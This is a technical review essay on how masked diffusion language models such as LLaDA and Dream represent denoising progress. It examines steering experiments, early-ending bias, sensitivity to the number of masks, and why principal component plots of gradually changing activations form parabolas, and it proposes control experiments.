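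*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) identifies neurons in the final layer of ordinary language models that change the model's confidence but rarely its top prediction. These neurons write to directions with almost no direct effect on word scores, and they change confidence through the normalisation. If LLaDA and Dream have a similar mechanism, a vector added near the end of the network could change confidence by acting on it directly, whether or not the model normally uses progress to set its confidence.

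### What else the mean vectors contain

A mean vector captures everything that changes on average during denoising, including the model's rising confidence. Adding the difference between a late and an early mean could therefore make the model more confident even if no layer used a count of the masks.

The averages also mix masked positions with visible words. At progress τ, a share τ of the response positions hold words, so

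μ(τ) = (1 − τ) × (mean at masks) + τ × (mean at words)

Suppose the value along some direction is 0 at masks and 10 at words, regardless of progress. The mean over all positions is then 2.5 at τ = 0.25 and 7.5 at τ = 0.75. Steering from the first stage to the second adds 5 at every position, which moves each mask halfway to the value at words. The model might become more confident because its masked positions now resemble finished ones, even though no individual activation in this example tracks progress. Computing the means from masked positions alone, and steering only those positions, would remove this problem.

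Rulli and colleagues accept part of the objection, since they don't regard the signal as a neutral counter. But if confidence is part of the signal, the steering experiment can't show that the model computes its progress first and adjusts its confidence in response.

Another difficulty is that steering works best in the layers where linear probes do worst. The paper's explanation is that averaging over many tokens reveals what a linear probe can't find in one. Both results can be true, because a small shift can be hard to detect in any one token and still change the average prediction when it affects every token at once. This explanation doesn't rule out that the shift acts mainly on confidence.

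A strong effect in a late layer also doesn't show that the model normally uses the signal there. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026), which examines how ordinary language models represent time horizons, copied whole activations from one run into another. The effect grew with depth in every model and condition, because fewer layers remained to undo the change. In one model, Llama-3.1-8B, the difference between class means had almost no causal effect. A difference of means doesn't always change a model's predictions, so the late-layer results in LLaDA and Dream were not inevitable.

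### How later layers undo an early push

Steering in early layers generally had no more effect than random vectors, except for sharp peaks at a few denoising steps. Rulli and colleagues steered LLaDA at layer 6 and used their probes to estimate τ in every later layer, with and without steering. The difference between the two estimates shrank with depth and nearly vanished by the final blocks, except when the target was an extreme, such as the end of denoising.

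The average hides large differences between denoising steps. When the researchers steered towards the last stage, the effect remained visible as far as layer 31 at early steps but disappeared within a few layers at later steps. This may be partly because moving to the last stage generally takes a longer vector from the first stage than from one close to the end.

They conclude that the models recompute their progress several times. This is plausible because steering leaves the masks in place, so attention heads in later layers can average over them again. But the readings could also recover without recomputation, because the residual stream usually gets longer as layers add to it. If the injected vector has length 2 and the stream grows from length 10 to 50, the vector's relative size falls from 20% to 4%.

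Later layers may also damp any disturbance, not just one to the progress signal. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* notes that models respond less to small changes the further the measured layer is from the disturbed one, and that the damping depends on the direction of the change. The LLaDA experiment would be stronger with a matching control, such as a push along a topic or style feature, tracked with probes trained on that feature. If that push faded equally fast, the recovery would not be specific to progress.

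Blocking attention to the masks in all layers after the sixth would test more directly whether LLaDA recomputes its estimate from them. Because blocking would also disturb the model in other ways, the comparison should be between two blocked runs, one with the push and one without. If their τ readings remained different, that would mean LLaDA normally restores the estimate by attending to the masks.

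### Task scores

Rulli and colleagues also measured how steering affects the models' answers on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), HumanEval (short programming tasks), and StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that require several facts). The steering targets are bins from 1 (start of denoising) to 100 (end), and the scores are percentages.

| Model and task | No steering | Target 1 | Target 25 | Target 50 | Target 75 | Target 100 |
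|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, GSM8K | 84.3 | 81.6 | 81.0 | 83.1 | 84.1 | 81.0 |
| LLaDA, HumanEval | 44.5 | 41.6 | 47.4 | 46.0 | 45.3 | 46.7 |
| LLaDA, StrategyQA | 69.5 | 63.1 | 69.5 | 66.6 | 65.3 | 69.2 |
| Dream, GSM8K | 68.8 | 51.6 | 61.5 | 59.5 | 56.9 | 23.1 |
| Dream, HumanEval | 35.0 | 28.0 | 32.9 | 35.0 | 29.4 | 23.8 |
| Dream, StrategyQA | 68.3 | 67.2 | 66.3 | 67.2 | 68.5 | 68.3 |

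LLaDA's benchmark scores changed little. On HumanEval, which has 164 problems, three percentage points is about five problems. These steady results are compatible with the large changes in confidence, because multiplying all of a position's word scores by the same factor changes the confidence but not the top word. If every position gets the same factor, the order in which the sampler fills them may hardly change either.

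Dream was far more sensitive. Its GSM8K score fell from 68.8 to 23.1 when the target was the end of denoising, and by at least 7 points for every other target. The published comparison doesn't include scores for random vectors of the same length, so it doesn't show how much of this loss is specific to the progress signal.

Wrong answers at target 100 mostly came from end-of-sequence tokens that Dream placed too soon, both at early positions and early in the run. Dream learned in training to follow the first end-of-sequence token with more of them, so a single one near the start could leave the rest of the response empty. StrategyQA may have been unaffected because a yes-or-no answer needs few words. Early endings explain the low score at target 100, but not why Dream lost 17 points when the researchers steered it towards the start.

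### Why responses end too early

Instruction-tuned masked models tend to end their responses too soon even without steering. Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Rainbow Padding*, trace this to how developers pad training responses of different lengths: they fill the unused positions with the same end-of-sequence token that marks the end of a response. The model learns that late positions almost always hold this token, so a sampler that starts with the most confident predictions fills those positions first. Each end-of-sequence token then raises the probability of another a few positions earlier.

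A longer response window produces shorter answers. Kim and colleagues trained two versions of LLaDA's base model on the same instructions. The first used ordinary padding. With a window of 1,024 tokens, it wrote an average of 1.4 tokens per answer on competition mathematics problems and solved 0.9% of them. The second used the end-of-sequence token only for genuine endings and filled the remaining positions with a repeating cycle of seven padding tokens. Its answers averaged 286 tokens, and it solved 34.3% of the problems.

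Rulli and colleagues suggest that steering amplifies an existing decoding bias. Steering towards the end makes end-of-sequence tokens even more probable, so the sampler picks them sooner. *Empirical Analysis of Decoding Biases in Masked Diffusion Models* (2025) describes two such biases, one towards the boundaries of the response and one towards trivial tokens, and corrects them by adjusting the order in which the sampler unmasks positions.

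Repeating the steering experiment on a version of Dream trained with the cycle of padding tokens would test this explanation. If GSM8K accuracy no longer collapsed at target 100, the padding convention would be the main cause of the original collapse. If accuracy still fell sharply, the false progress signal would be lowering it in some other way.

The timing of the push could matter too. In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on four text diffusion models and measured when features for topic, sentiment and style grow during generation. In MDLM, the topic features completed half their growth within the first 2% of the run, while the sentiment features took 23%. In Dream, all the growth came in the final quarter.

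They then steered each attribute most strongly at the stages where its features normally grow. In MDLM, a classifier detected a single steered attribute with 89% confidence, about the same as with constant steering. Perplexity, a measure of how unlikely another language model finds the text, was 60 with this schedule, compared with 86 with constant steering and 46 without steering. Across all four models, the schedule gave better text than constant steering in 82.2% of comparisons at equal levels of control.

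These results show that the same steering can do much more harm at some stages than at others. They don't show that the models use a progress signal, because the researchers' program supplies the schedule and the features may grow simply because more words become visible. Steering Dream towards the end during only one part of the run would show whether steering at that stage makes the mathematics score collapse. The most harmful stage is probably the first few steps, when the response has no other words that conflict with an early ending.

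### Expected length and progress

A model can estimate the length of its answer before it has made much progress in denoising. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to explain photosynthesis in two sentences. After one denoising step, it gave padding a probability of nearly 100% at every position beyond 55, and the finished answer had 50 tokens.

Rossi, Cirò and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Language Models Are Natively Length-Aware*, found something similar in LLaDA. They ran the model once on a fully masked response and took φ, its probability of an end-of-sequence token at each position. From these they estimated the probability that the answer ends by position ℓ:

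P(end by ℓ) = 1 − (1 − φ₁)(1 − φ₂) … (1 − φ_ℓ)

If the first four values are 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, the estimates are 0.10, 0.37, 0.75 and 0.95. With a threshold of 0.9, the program would keep four positions and delete the rest of the window before generation starts. The formula treats the positions as independent, but one end-of-sequence token makes the next almost certain.

On a test of instruction-following, this reduced the average number of masks in the starting window from 1,280 to about 135 and raised accuracy from 48.0% to 54.6%. Accuracy on GSM8K did not change significantly (56.2% to 54.6%). When Rossi and colleagues instead drew window lengths from the model's predictions for other benchmarks, accuracy on the instruction-following test was lower, so the benefit did not come simply from a shorter window.

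Changing the size of the starting window also had little effect on the predicted length. Kim and colleagues found that longer windows produce shorter answers, but both results can hold because the measurements come from different points in the run. Even if the first prediction is sound, the sampler can still ruin the answer by filling the tail first and letting the endings spread backwards.

Expected length differs from denoising progress, because every response has τ = 0 at the first step but the predicted lengths already differ. The two could still share directions in the activations. *How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) used a linear probe to predict the number of tokens remaining in an ordinary language model's response, even though such a model has no masks. When the model wrote "Wait" and began to reconsider, the prediction rose by more than 70 tokens on average.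 In Llama-3.1-8B, adding the probe's direction made answers to GSM8K problems longer, and subtracting it made them shorter.

Steering Dream towards τ = 1 may also affect its estimate of how much is left to write. Comparing windows of different sizes could separate progress from the number of remaining masks. At τ = 0.5, a 128-token response has 64 masks left and a 512-token response has 256, so a vector computed from the difference between these two cases would reflect the number of remaining masks with progress held constant.

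### Patching the mask fraction in small models

Catruna and Radoi changed a narrower part of the activations, the component along the direction that a linear probe uses to read the mask fraction after the first attention layer. They ran a model on a heavily masked text, copied this component at one masked position, and inserted it at the same position in a lightly masked version of the text, changing nothing else.

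In their earlier test, adding distant masks while keeping the nearby words fixed raised the entropy of the prediction by 0.29 to 0.45 nats. They scored the patch by how much of this gap it reproduced:

share recovered = (patched entropy − low entropy) / (high entropy − low entropy)

Across the six models, patching recovered between 13% and 88% of the entropy gap between inputs with few masks and inputs with many, with a mean of about 40%. For example, if the entropy were 3.00 nats with few masks and 3.40 with many, a patch that recovered 40% of the gap would raise it from 3.00 to 3.16. A patch of equal size along a random direction had little effect.

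Unlike the distant masks, the patch hides no words, so its effect is better evidence that these models use the mask fraction.

The recovered share is harder to interpret. Catruna and Radoi expected it to be partial because they patched only one position, and later attention layers can recompute the true mask fraction from the other positions. Lost information also limits the share. If hidden words cause half of a model's entropy gap, a patch that transferred the mask fraction perfectly would recover only 50% of the gap, so the 40% figure could be most of what the signal contributes.

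These models have no feed-forward layers or non-linear normalisation, so a patch of a given size along the direction changes a given word's score by the same amount in every text, apart from the effects of later attention layers. Multiplying the direction by the output matrix would show which words' scores rise. If these were mostly common words, the models would be relying on word frequencies when little of the text is visible.

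The mask fraction does not control all of the models' behavior. The two-layer models remained good at copying from repeated text as masking rose to 90%, when the two words on each side of a masked position stayed visible. The gain in log probability from the repetition rose slightly, from 4.31 to 4.71 nats.

### Extra masks that hide no words

LLaDA and Dream respond to the number of masks even when the visible text stays the same. In *Masks Can Be Distracting*, Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues (2025) gave both models 50 solved multiple-choice examples followed by a new question with a one-token answer. Ten of the examples illustrated the relevant rule, such as "choose the adjective", and the other 40 were about numbers. They then appended extra masks after the answer position, ran the model once and scored only the answer.

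Appending extra masks lowered LLaDA's accuracy by up to 23 percentage points in the base model and 27 in the instruction-tuned one. Appending dots instead lowered it by up to 3 and 10 points, so repetition alone can't explain most of the loss. In Dream, about 20 extra masks reduced accuracy by 6 and 8 points, and dots had a similar effect. Piskorz and colleagues suggest that masks affect Dream less because its training started from the weights of an ordinary language model.

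The extra masks hide no words and don't affect the right answer, so an ideal predictor should give the same answer with or without them. But the experiment doesn't change τ, which is 0 in every version because every response position is masked. It changes the number of masks and their share of the whole sequence. With a 1,000-token prompt, that share is 0.1% for one mask and 17% for 200. This difference would affect an attention head that averaged over the entire sequence, but not one that tracked only the progress of the response.

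A simple change in confidence can't explain the result either, because flattening the probabilities would leave the most likely answer in place, and the models' top answers changed. The masks may instead draw attention away from the examples. On a normalised scale of each token's influence on the answer, LLaDA's masks averaged about 0.22 to 0.23, compared with 0.005 to 0.017 for other tokens.

Models also use masked positions for computation. *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* (He, Welleck and Fried, 2026) found that models predict a word less well when they can't jointly predict the other unknown words, including those that the sampler won't fill at that step. Adding masks therefore changes the mask fraction and also gives the model more positions to compute with.

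The model may also use the number of masks as a cue to the answer's length. During instruction tuning, LLaDA never received fewer masked or padded positions than the answer needed. Piskorz and colleagues speculate that this could explain a dip in its GSM8K accuracy at around 25 to 30 masks, too many for a bare number but too few for a full solution.

Fine-tuning weakened LLaDA's dependence on mask count. The training loss penalised any difference between the model's predictions for the same text with two different numbers of appended masks. With a few decoding steps, the relative drop from the best to the worst mask count shrank from 15.5% to 7.9% in the base model and from 27.5% to 17.0% in the instruction-tuned one. Much of the sensitivity therefore comes from training and is not inherent in the architecture.

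The fine-tuned models would be useful for checking the steering results. If probes could still read the mask count from the models' activations, the models would be carrying information that they had largely stopped using. If the original steering vectors changed confidence as much as before fine-tuning, they would probably be acting on confidence directly.

### A test that would separate progress from lost information

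The best control would change τ without hiding any information, then patch only the progress signal. Suppose a response quotes a 150-token passage from the prompt and continues with a 100-token answer, half of which is masked. With the quotation visible, 200 of the 250 response positions are unmasked and τ is 0.8. Masking the quotation lowers τ to 0.2, but the prompt still contains its full text.

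The researchers would first compare the model's confidence at the masked answer positions in the two versions. If it were the same, the model would not be using τ to set its confidence in this setting. If it were lower with the quotation masked, they could copy the component along the progress direction from the first version into the second. They should do this at every early and middle layer, where linear probes can read τ, so that later layers can't restore the old value.

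They would also need to compute a confidence direction from easy and hard texts with equal τ, and remove any overlap with it from the progress direction. If the remaining component brought the model's confidence back up, progress would be affecting the predictions. If confidence stayed low, the extra masks would probably be lowering it in another way, such as by drawing attention away from the words.

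## The shape of the progress representation

In each layer of LLaDA and Dream, the 100 mean activation vectors that Rulli and colleagues computed lie close to a smooth curve that is almost straight and bends once. Almost any gradual change produces a similar curve, so the shape alone is weak evidence that the models have a dedicated code for progress.

### A parabola in every layer

Principal component analysis (PCA) ranks directions by how much a set of points varies along them. Take the points (0, 0), (4, 1) and (8, 0). They vary much more horizontally than vertically, so the first component is horizontal and explains 98% of the variance. The second is vertical and explains the other 2%. Plotting the second component against the first shows a low arch.

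The mean vectors have thousands of dimensions, but in LLaDA the first component usually explains over 90% of the variance within a layer. Plotted against each other, the first two components trace a parabola. To compare layers, Rulli and colleagues rescaled both components to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then averaged the curves. The curves for LLaDA's layers stayed within about 0.1 of the average.

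The rescaling makes the bend look larger than it is. If the first component explains 90% of the variance and the second 5%, the true curve is about a quarter as tall as it is wide.

Dream's layers also share a parabola, but the positions of its two ends differ from layer to layer. In a three-dimensional plot of layer 25, the vectors for the first and last stages lie far from all the others. This may help explain why steering Dream towards either end lowered its mathematics score more than steering it towards the middle. Reaching an outlying point takes a longer steering vector, which disturbs the network more.

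### Steering within one or two components

To find out which part of a steering vector matters, Rulli and colleagues split it into a part within the first few components and a perpendicular remainder. They rescaled each part to the length of the original vector and steered with each separately. In both models, the first component alone affected confidence and entropy similarly to the whole vector, and the first two together matched it closely. The remainder had small effects with no clear trend.

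The match was nearly guaranteed because the restricted vector is almost the same as the original. If two components contain 97% of a steering vector's squared length, the vector restricted to them has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the original. If one component contains 90%, the similarity is still 0.95.

The result for the remainder is more informative. If the remainder holds 3% of the squared length, restoring the full length magnifies it almost sixfold, and even then it did not shift confidence in a consistent direction. But each mean vector averages a limited number of tokens, so it contains some random error. Much of the remainder could be this error, in which case the test resembles the earlier comparison with random vectors.

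The experiment therefore shows that the effect of steering comes from the direction along which the averages change most, but that direction could represent confidence just as well as progress.

### Why gradual change produces a parabola

The outcome of PCA depends only on the distances between the points. Suppose the squared distance between the mean vectors for stages τ and u equals the gap |τ − u|, whatever the stages are. If f(τ) is the value of a component at stage τ and λ is the variance it explains, then

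λ f(τ) = −½ ∫ |τ − u| f(u) du + constant

Differentiating twice gives λf″ = −f, so every component is a wave. Because f averages zero, its slope is also zero at both ends, which leaves only waves with a whole number of half-cycles:

f(τ) = cos(πkτ), with λ = 1/(π²k²) for k = 1, 2, 3, …

The first component is cos(πτ) and the second is cos(2πτ). By the double-angle formula,

cos(2πτ) = 2cos²(πτ) − 1

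If x is the first component and y the second, then y = 2x² − 1, which is a parabola.

| Progress τ | First component, cos(πτ) | Second component, cos(2πτ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.75 | −0.71 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 |

The derivation uses no facts about language, masks or counting. Its assumption also holds for a random walk, which takes each step in a random direction. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) derives the same cosines and confirms them with a walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. The first two components of such a walk trace a parabola even though its steps have no preferred direction.

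The exact curve depends on the rule for the distances. *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (Diaconis, Goel and Holmes, 2008) studies points on a line whose similarity fades exponentially with distance. The first two components are waves with frequencies of 3.67 and 6.39, close to π and 2π. Because 3.67 is slightly more than π, the first wave turns back just before each end, so the parabola becomes a horseshoe with inward-curling tips. The paper also gives a more general reason why the plot bends once, which is that for similarity matrices of this kind, the first component always rises and the second has a single peak or trough.

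LLaDA probably roughly meets the assumption, because neighbouring stages share nearly all their text. In a 100-token response, the texts at τ = 0.50 and τ = 0.51 differ by only one token.

The share of variance is more informative than the shape. In a random walk, the first component explains 61% of the variance and the second 15%, well short of the 90% in LLaDA. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein note that when a walk has a constant drift, its first component aligns with the direction of the drift over many steps. LLaDA's mean vectors must therefore move fairly steadily in one direction. Progress would cause such a drift, but so would rising confidence or the growing share of visible words.

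### Horseshoes in votes and microbes

Statisticians have known this shape for decades as the horseshoe or arch effect. Diaconis and colleagues found it in the records of 401 members of the US House of Representatives across 669 votes in 2005. They used multidimensional scaling, a relative of PCA that starts from the distances between points. The plot showed two horseshoes, one for each party, and the order of members along them mostly matched outside ratings of how liberal they were.

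The political order was therefore real, but the bend came from the way they measured disagreement, not from a second political dimension. Their measure compresses large distances, so a disagreement of 0.1 counts as 0.095, while one of 1.0 counts as only 0.63.

Biologists disagree about how to interpret the same horseshoe shape in microbiome data. *Applications and Comparison of Dimensionality Reduction Methods for Microbiome Data* attributes it to dissimilarity measures that reach a maximum. Once two soil samples have no microbes in common, the measure can't rise further, however much the soils differ in acidity. Morton, Toran and colleagues (2017), in *Uncovering the Horseshoe Effect in Microbial Analyses*, reject the view that the horseshoe is an artefact and argue that it helps researchers discover microbial niches. Both accounts are compatible with the curve reflecting a real gradient,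 such as acidity.

Even the order of the mean vectors along the curve is less of a discovery than the order of the politicians was, because Rulli and colleagues sorted the activations by progress before averaging them. Diaconis and colleagues did not give their method the order that it recovered.

*Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) warns neuroscientists about the same problem. Brain recordings change smoothly over time, so PCA often finds waves in them even when the brain activity contains no oscillation. Many different datasets have the same principal components, so it is hard to infer from the components what process produced the data.

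### Other ways to bend the curve

A parabola could also come from averaging over masked and visible positions together. If activations along one direction average 0 at masks and 10 at words throughout, the overall mean is 10τ, which rises in a straight line. Along a perpendicular direction, suppose masks again average 0, while words start at 10 and fall steadily to 0. The overall mean is now

τ × 10(1 − τ)

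This is 0 at the start, 2.5 halfway through and 0 at the end. Together the two directions form an exact parabola, and the first component explains 94% of the variance. These figures resemble those for LLaDA, even though the masked positions in the example contain no information about progress. Real masked positions do contain some, since probes can predict τ from them, but we can't tell from the published curve how much they contribute to its shape. Computing a curve from masked positions alone would show this.

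Small differences in timing can have the same effect. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* describes neurons that all follow one signal z, each with a slightly different delay. For a small delay δ,

z(τ + δ) ≈ z(τ) + δ × z′(τ)

so the signal's slope, z′, appears as an extra component. The same would happen if the numbers in LLaDA's activation vectors followed a single signal with slightly different delays. If that signal were a logistic curve, which rises in an S-shape from 0 to 1, its slope would be proportional to z(1 − z). A plot of the slope against the signal would again be a parabola.

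### The same shape in different directions

PCA plots don't show which way a curve points in the original space, so two layers can have identical parabolas even if their curves are perpendicular. Rulli and colleagues therefore also measured the cosine similarity between mean vectors for the same stage in different layers, after subtracting each layer's overall average.

In LLaDA, most layers represent a given stage in similar directions, and the similarity declines with the distance between layers. The directions in layer 32, the last, are nearly perpendicular to those in the other layers. Dream's layers fall into three blocks: 1 to 6, 7 to 20, and 21 to 27. Directions are similar within a block and much less similar between blocks, and the last layer's directions again differ from those in the other layers.

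Any transformer should show some alignment between layers, because each layer adds its output to what is already in the residual stream. If ten layers in a row added nothing related to progress, their mean vectors would be perfectly aligned. The breaks are more informative, because a layer can lower the cosine similarity to 0.1 only by canceling most of the old signal or adding a perpendicular one about ten times as long. A break at the last layer is unsurprising, since the model computes its word probabilities from that layer's output.

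Rulli and colleagues suggest that swapping mean vectors between aligned layers would have similar effects downstream, but their steering results give some reason to doubt this. Although most of LLaDA's layers are aligned, steering changed the model's confidence strongly near the end of the network and only slightly more than random vectors did near the start. A direction's effect must also depend on its size relative to the rest of the stream and on how many layers remain to undo it. Injecting one layer's steering vector into another, keeping its length constant, would test the suggestion.

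### Opposite outputs within a layer

Within each layer, attention adds its output to the residual stream before the feed-forward network adds its own. Rulli and colleagues computed mean vectors for these outputs separately. In both models, the two vectors for a given stage point in nearly opposite directions from the centre of the curve and lie at roughly the same distance from it.

Rulli and colleagues hypothesise that this opposition helps the model correct the signal, which would fit the recovery they saw after steering an early layer. Suppose, for example, that the signal in the stream has strength s, and that at every layer attention measures the true progress τ and adds 0.2τ, while the feed-forward network subtracts 0.2s. The signal settles at s = τ, where the two outputs cancel. If an experimenter then pushes s away from τ, each layer removes a fifth of the remaining error, leaving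 about 11% after ten layers.

Opposite averages don't prove that the model works this way. The feed-forward network might subtract an amount that depends on something else that rises during denoising, such as confidence in the next word to be filled in. The averages would look the same, but the network would not correct an error in s. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could change s just before the feed-forward network and measure whether the network's output changes in the opposite direction.

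### Counts, weekdays and years

Rulli and colleagues compare their curve with curves other researchers have found in ordinary language models. The strongest evidence that a language model encodes a changing quantity comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. To do this, the model has to track the number of characters in the current line, which its input does not include.

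Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. Six components explained 95% of the variance among these averages, which formed a twisting curve. A linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, so its accuracy did not show that the code was curved.

Extra dimensions are useful because a curve can keep 150 counts distinct using vectors of similar length. On a straight line, the counts would either sit too close together to tell apart or require some very long vectors. LLaDA's straighter curve would suit a rougher estimate of progress, which might be enough for adjusting confidence. However, the number of components alone can't identify a code, since a random walk needs about 12 to explain 95% of its variance.

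The evidence for a code in Claude 3.5 Haiku comes from changing its activations and from examining how later parts of the model use them. Removing the six-dimensional space from the activations greatly worsened predictions only where the next token was a line break. When researchers changed only this space, replacing the mean activation for one count with the mean for another, they changed whether the model broke the line.

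Gurnee and colleagues also found attention heads that compare the character count with the line width. In the residual stream, the vectors for matching counts and widths have a cosine similarity of only about 0.25. Within one of these heads, the vector for a count aligns almost perfectly with that for a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. Several of these heads, with different offsets, together estimate how many characters remain on the line.

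In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) studied the days of the week and the months, whose representations form circles in several language models. They asked Mistral 7B questions such as what day comes two days after Monday, changed the activation's position on the circle to that of another day, and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation at the day's token. When they tried points inside and outside the circle, the answer depended mainly on the angle.

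GPT-2, an older and smaller model, also arranges days and months in circles, but it solved only 8 of 49 weekday problems and 10 of 144 month problems. A model can therefore contain an orderly shape without being able to use it for the calculation it seems suited to.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain how such shapes can arise from the statistics of text. How often the names of two months appear near each other depends mostly on the time between the months. They prove that if it depends only on that time, simple word embeddings learned from these co-occurrences alone vary as waves along their principal components. Months form a circle because December leads back to January, while years form an open curve because their sequence has a beginning and an end.

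The months still formed a circle after all co-occurrences between months were removed from the statistics. Seasonal words such as "ski" and "beach" contain enough information to put the months in order, so the shape doesn't depend on the model learning the order from the month names themselves.

Rulli and colleagues point out that denoising progress is a property of a whole sequence, unlike a month or a year, which has a name that can occur near other words. The co-occurrence explanation therefore doesn't apply directly, but the mathematics is closely related because both derivations require only a similarity that depends on distance in time.

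*Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) takes short passages of natural text that end in a weekday and swaps in the other six days. The preceding text mostly shifts the points for all seven days together and does not systematically move them to positions between neighbouring days. A ring drawn through the seven points on such a plot can therefore suggest intermediate values that ordinary text rarely produces.

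Responses pass through intermediate values of τ as they fill in. It is less clear whether individual tokens follow the curve, because their activations vary widely around the averages. Researchers could test this by tracking a single position while adding masks elsewhere in the same text and checking whether its activation moves along the curve.

### What would identify a dedicated code

The most direct test would be to remove the plane containing the parabola from LLaDA's activations, as Gurnee and colleagues did with the character count. If this worsened only the predictions that should depend on progress, such as where the response ends, that would favour a dedicated code for progress. If it worsened all predictions, the plane would probably also contain other information. Removing the plane at a single early layer might not be enough, because later layers could rebuild the signal from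 the masks.

Finding a part of the network that uses the curve would be even stronger evidence. An attention head that responded to a particular stage across many unrelated texts, and whose response changed a later prediction, would be hard to explain as a by-product of gradual change.

Experimenters could also move activations off the parabola. On the ideal curve, the second component has the same value at τ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, so its value alone can't separate early stages from late ones. Changing it while holding the first component fixed would show whether the bend affects the model's behavior. If confidence responded only to the first component, a single direction would explain the effect of steering without the parabola.

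A model that does no denoising would also be a useful baseline for Dream's curve. Researchers could average the activations of Qwen2.5-7B, the ordinary language model Dream was built from, at each stage of writing an answer and run the same analysis. An equally strong first component and a similar bend would suggest that much of Dream's curve comes from the gradual accumulation of text. The comparison would be imperfect because ordinary language models also contain information about how much of an answer remains. An untrained copy of Dream would provide a second baseline.
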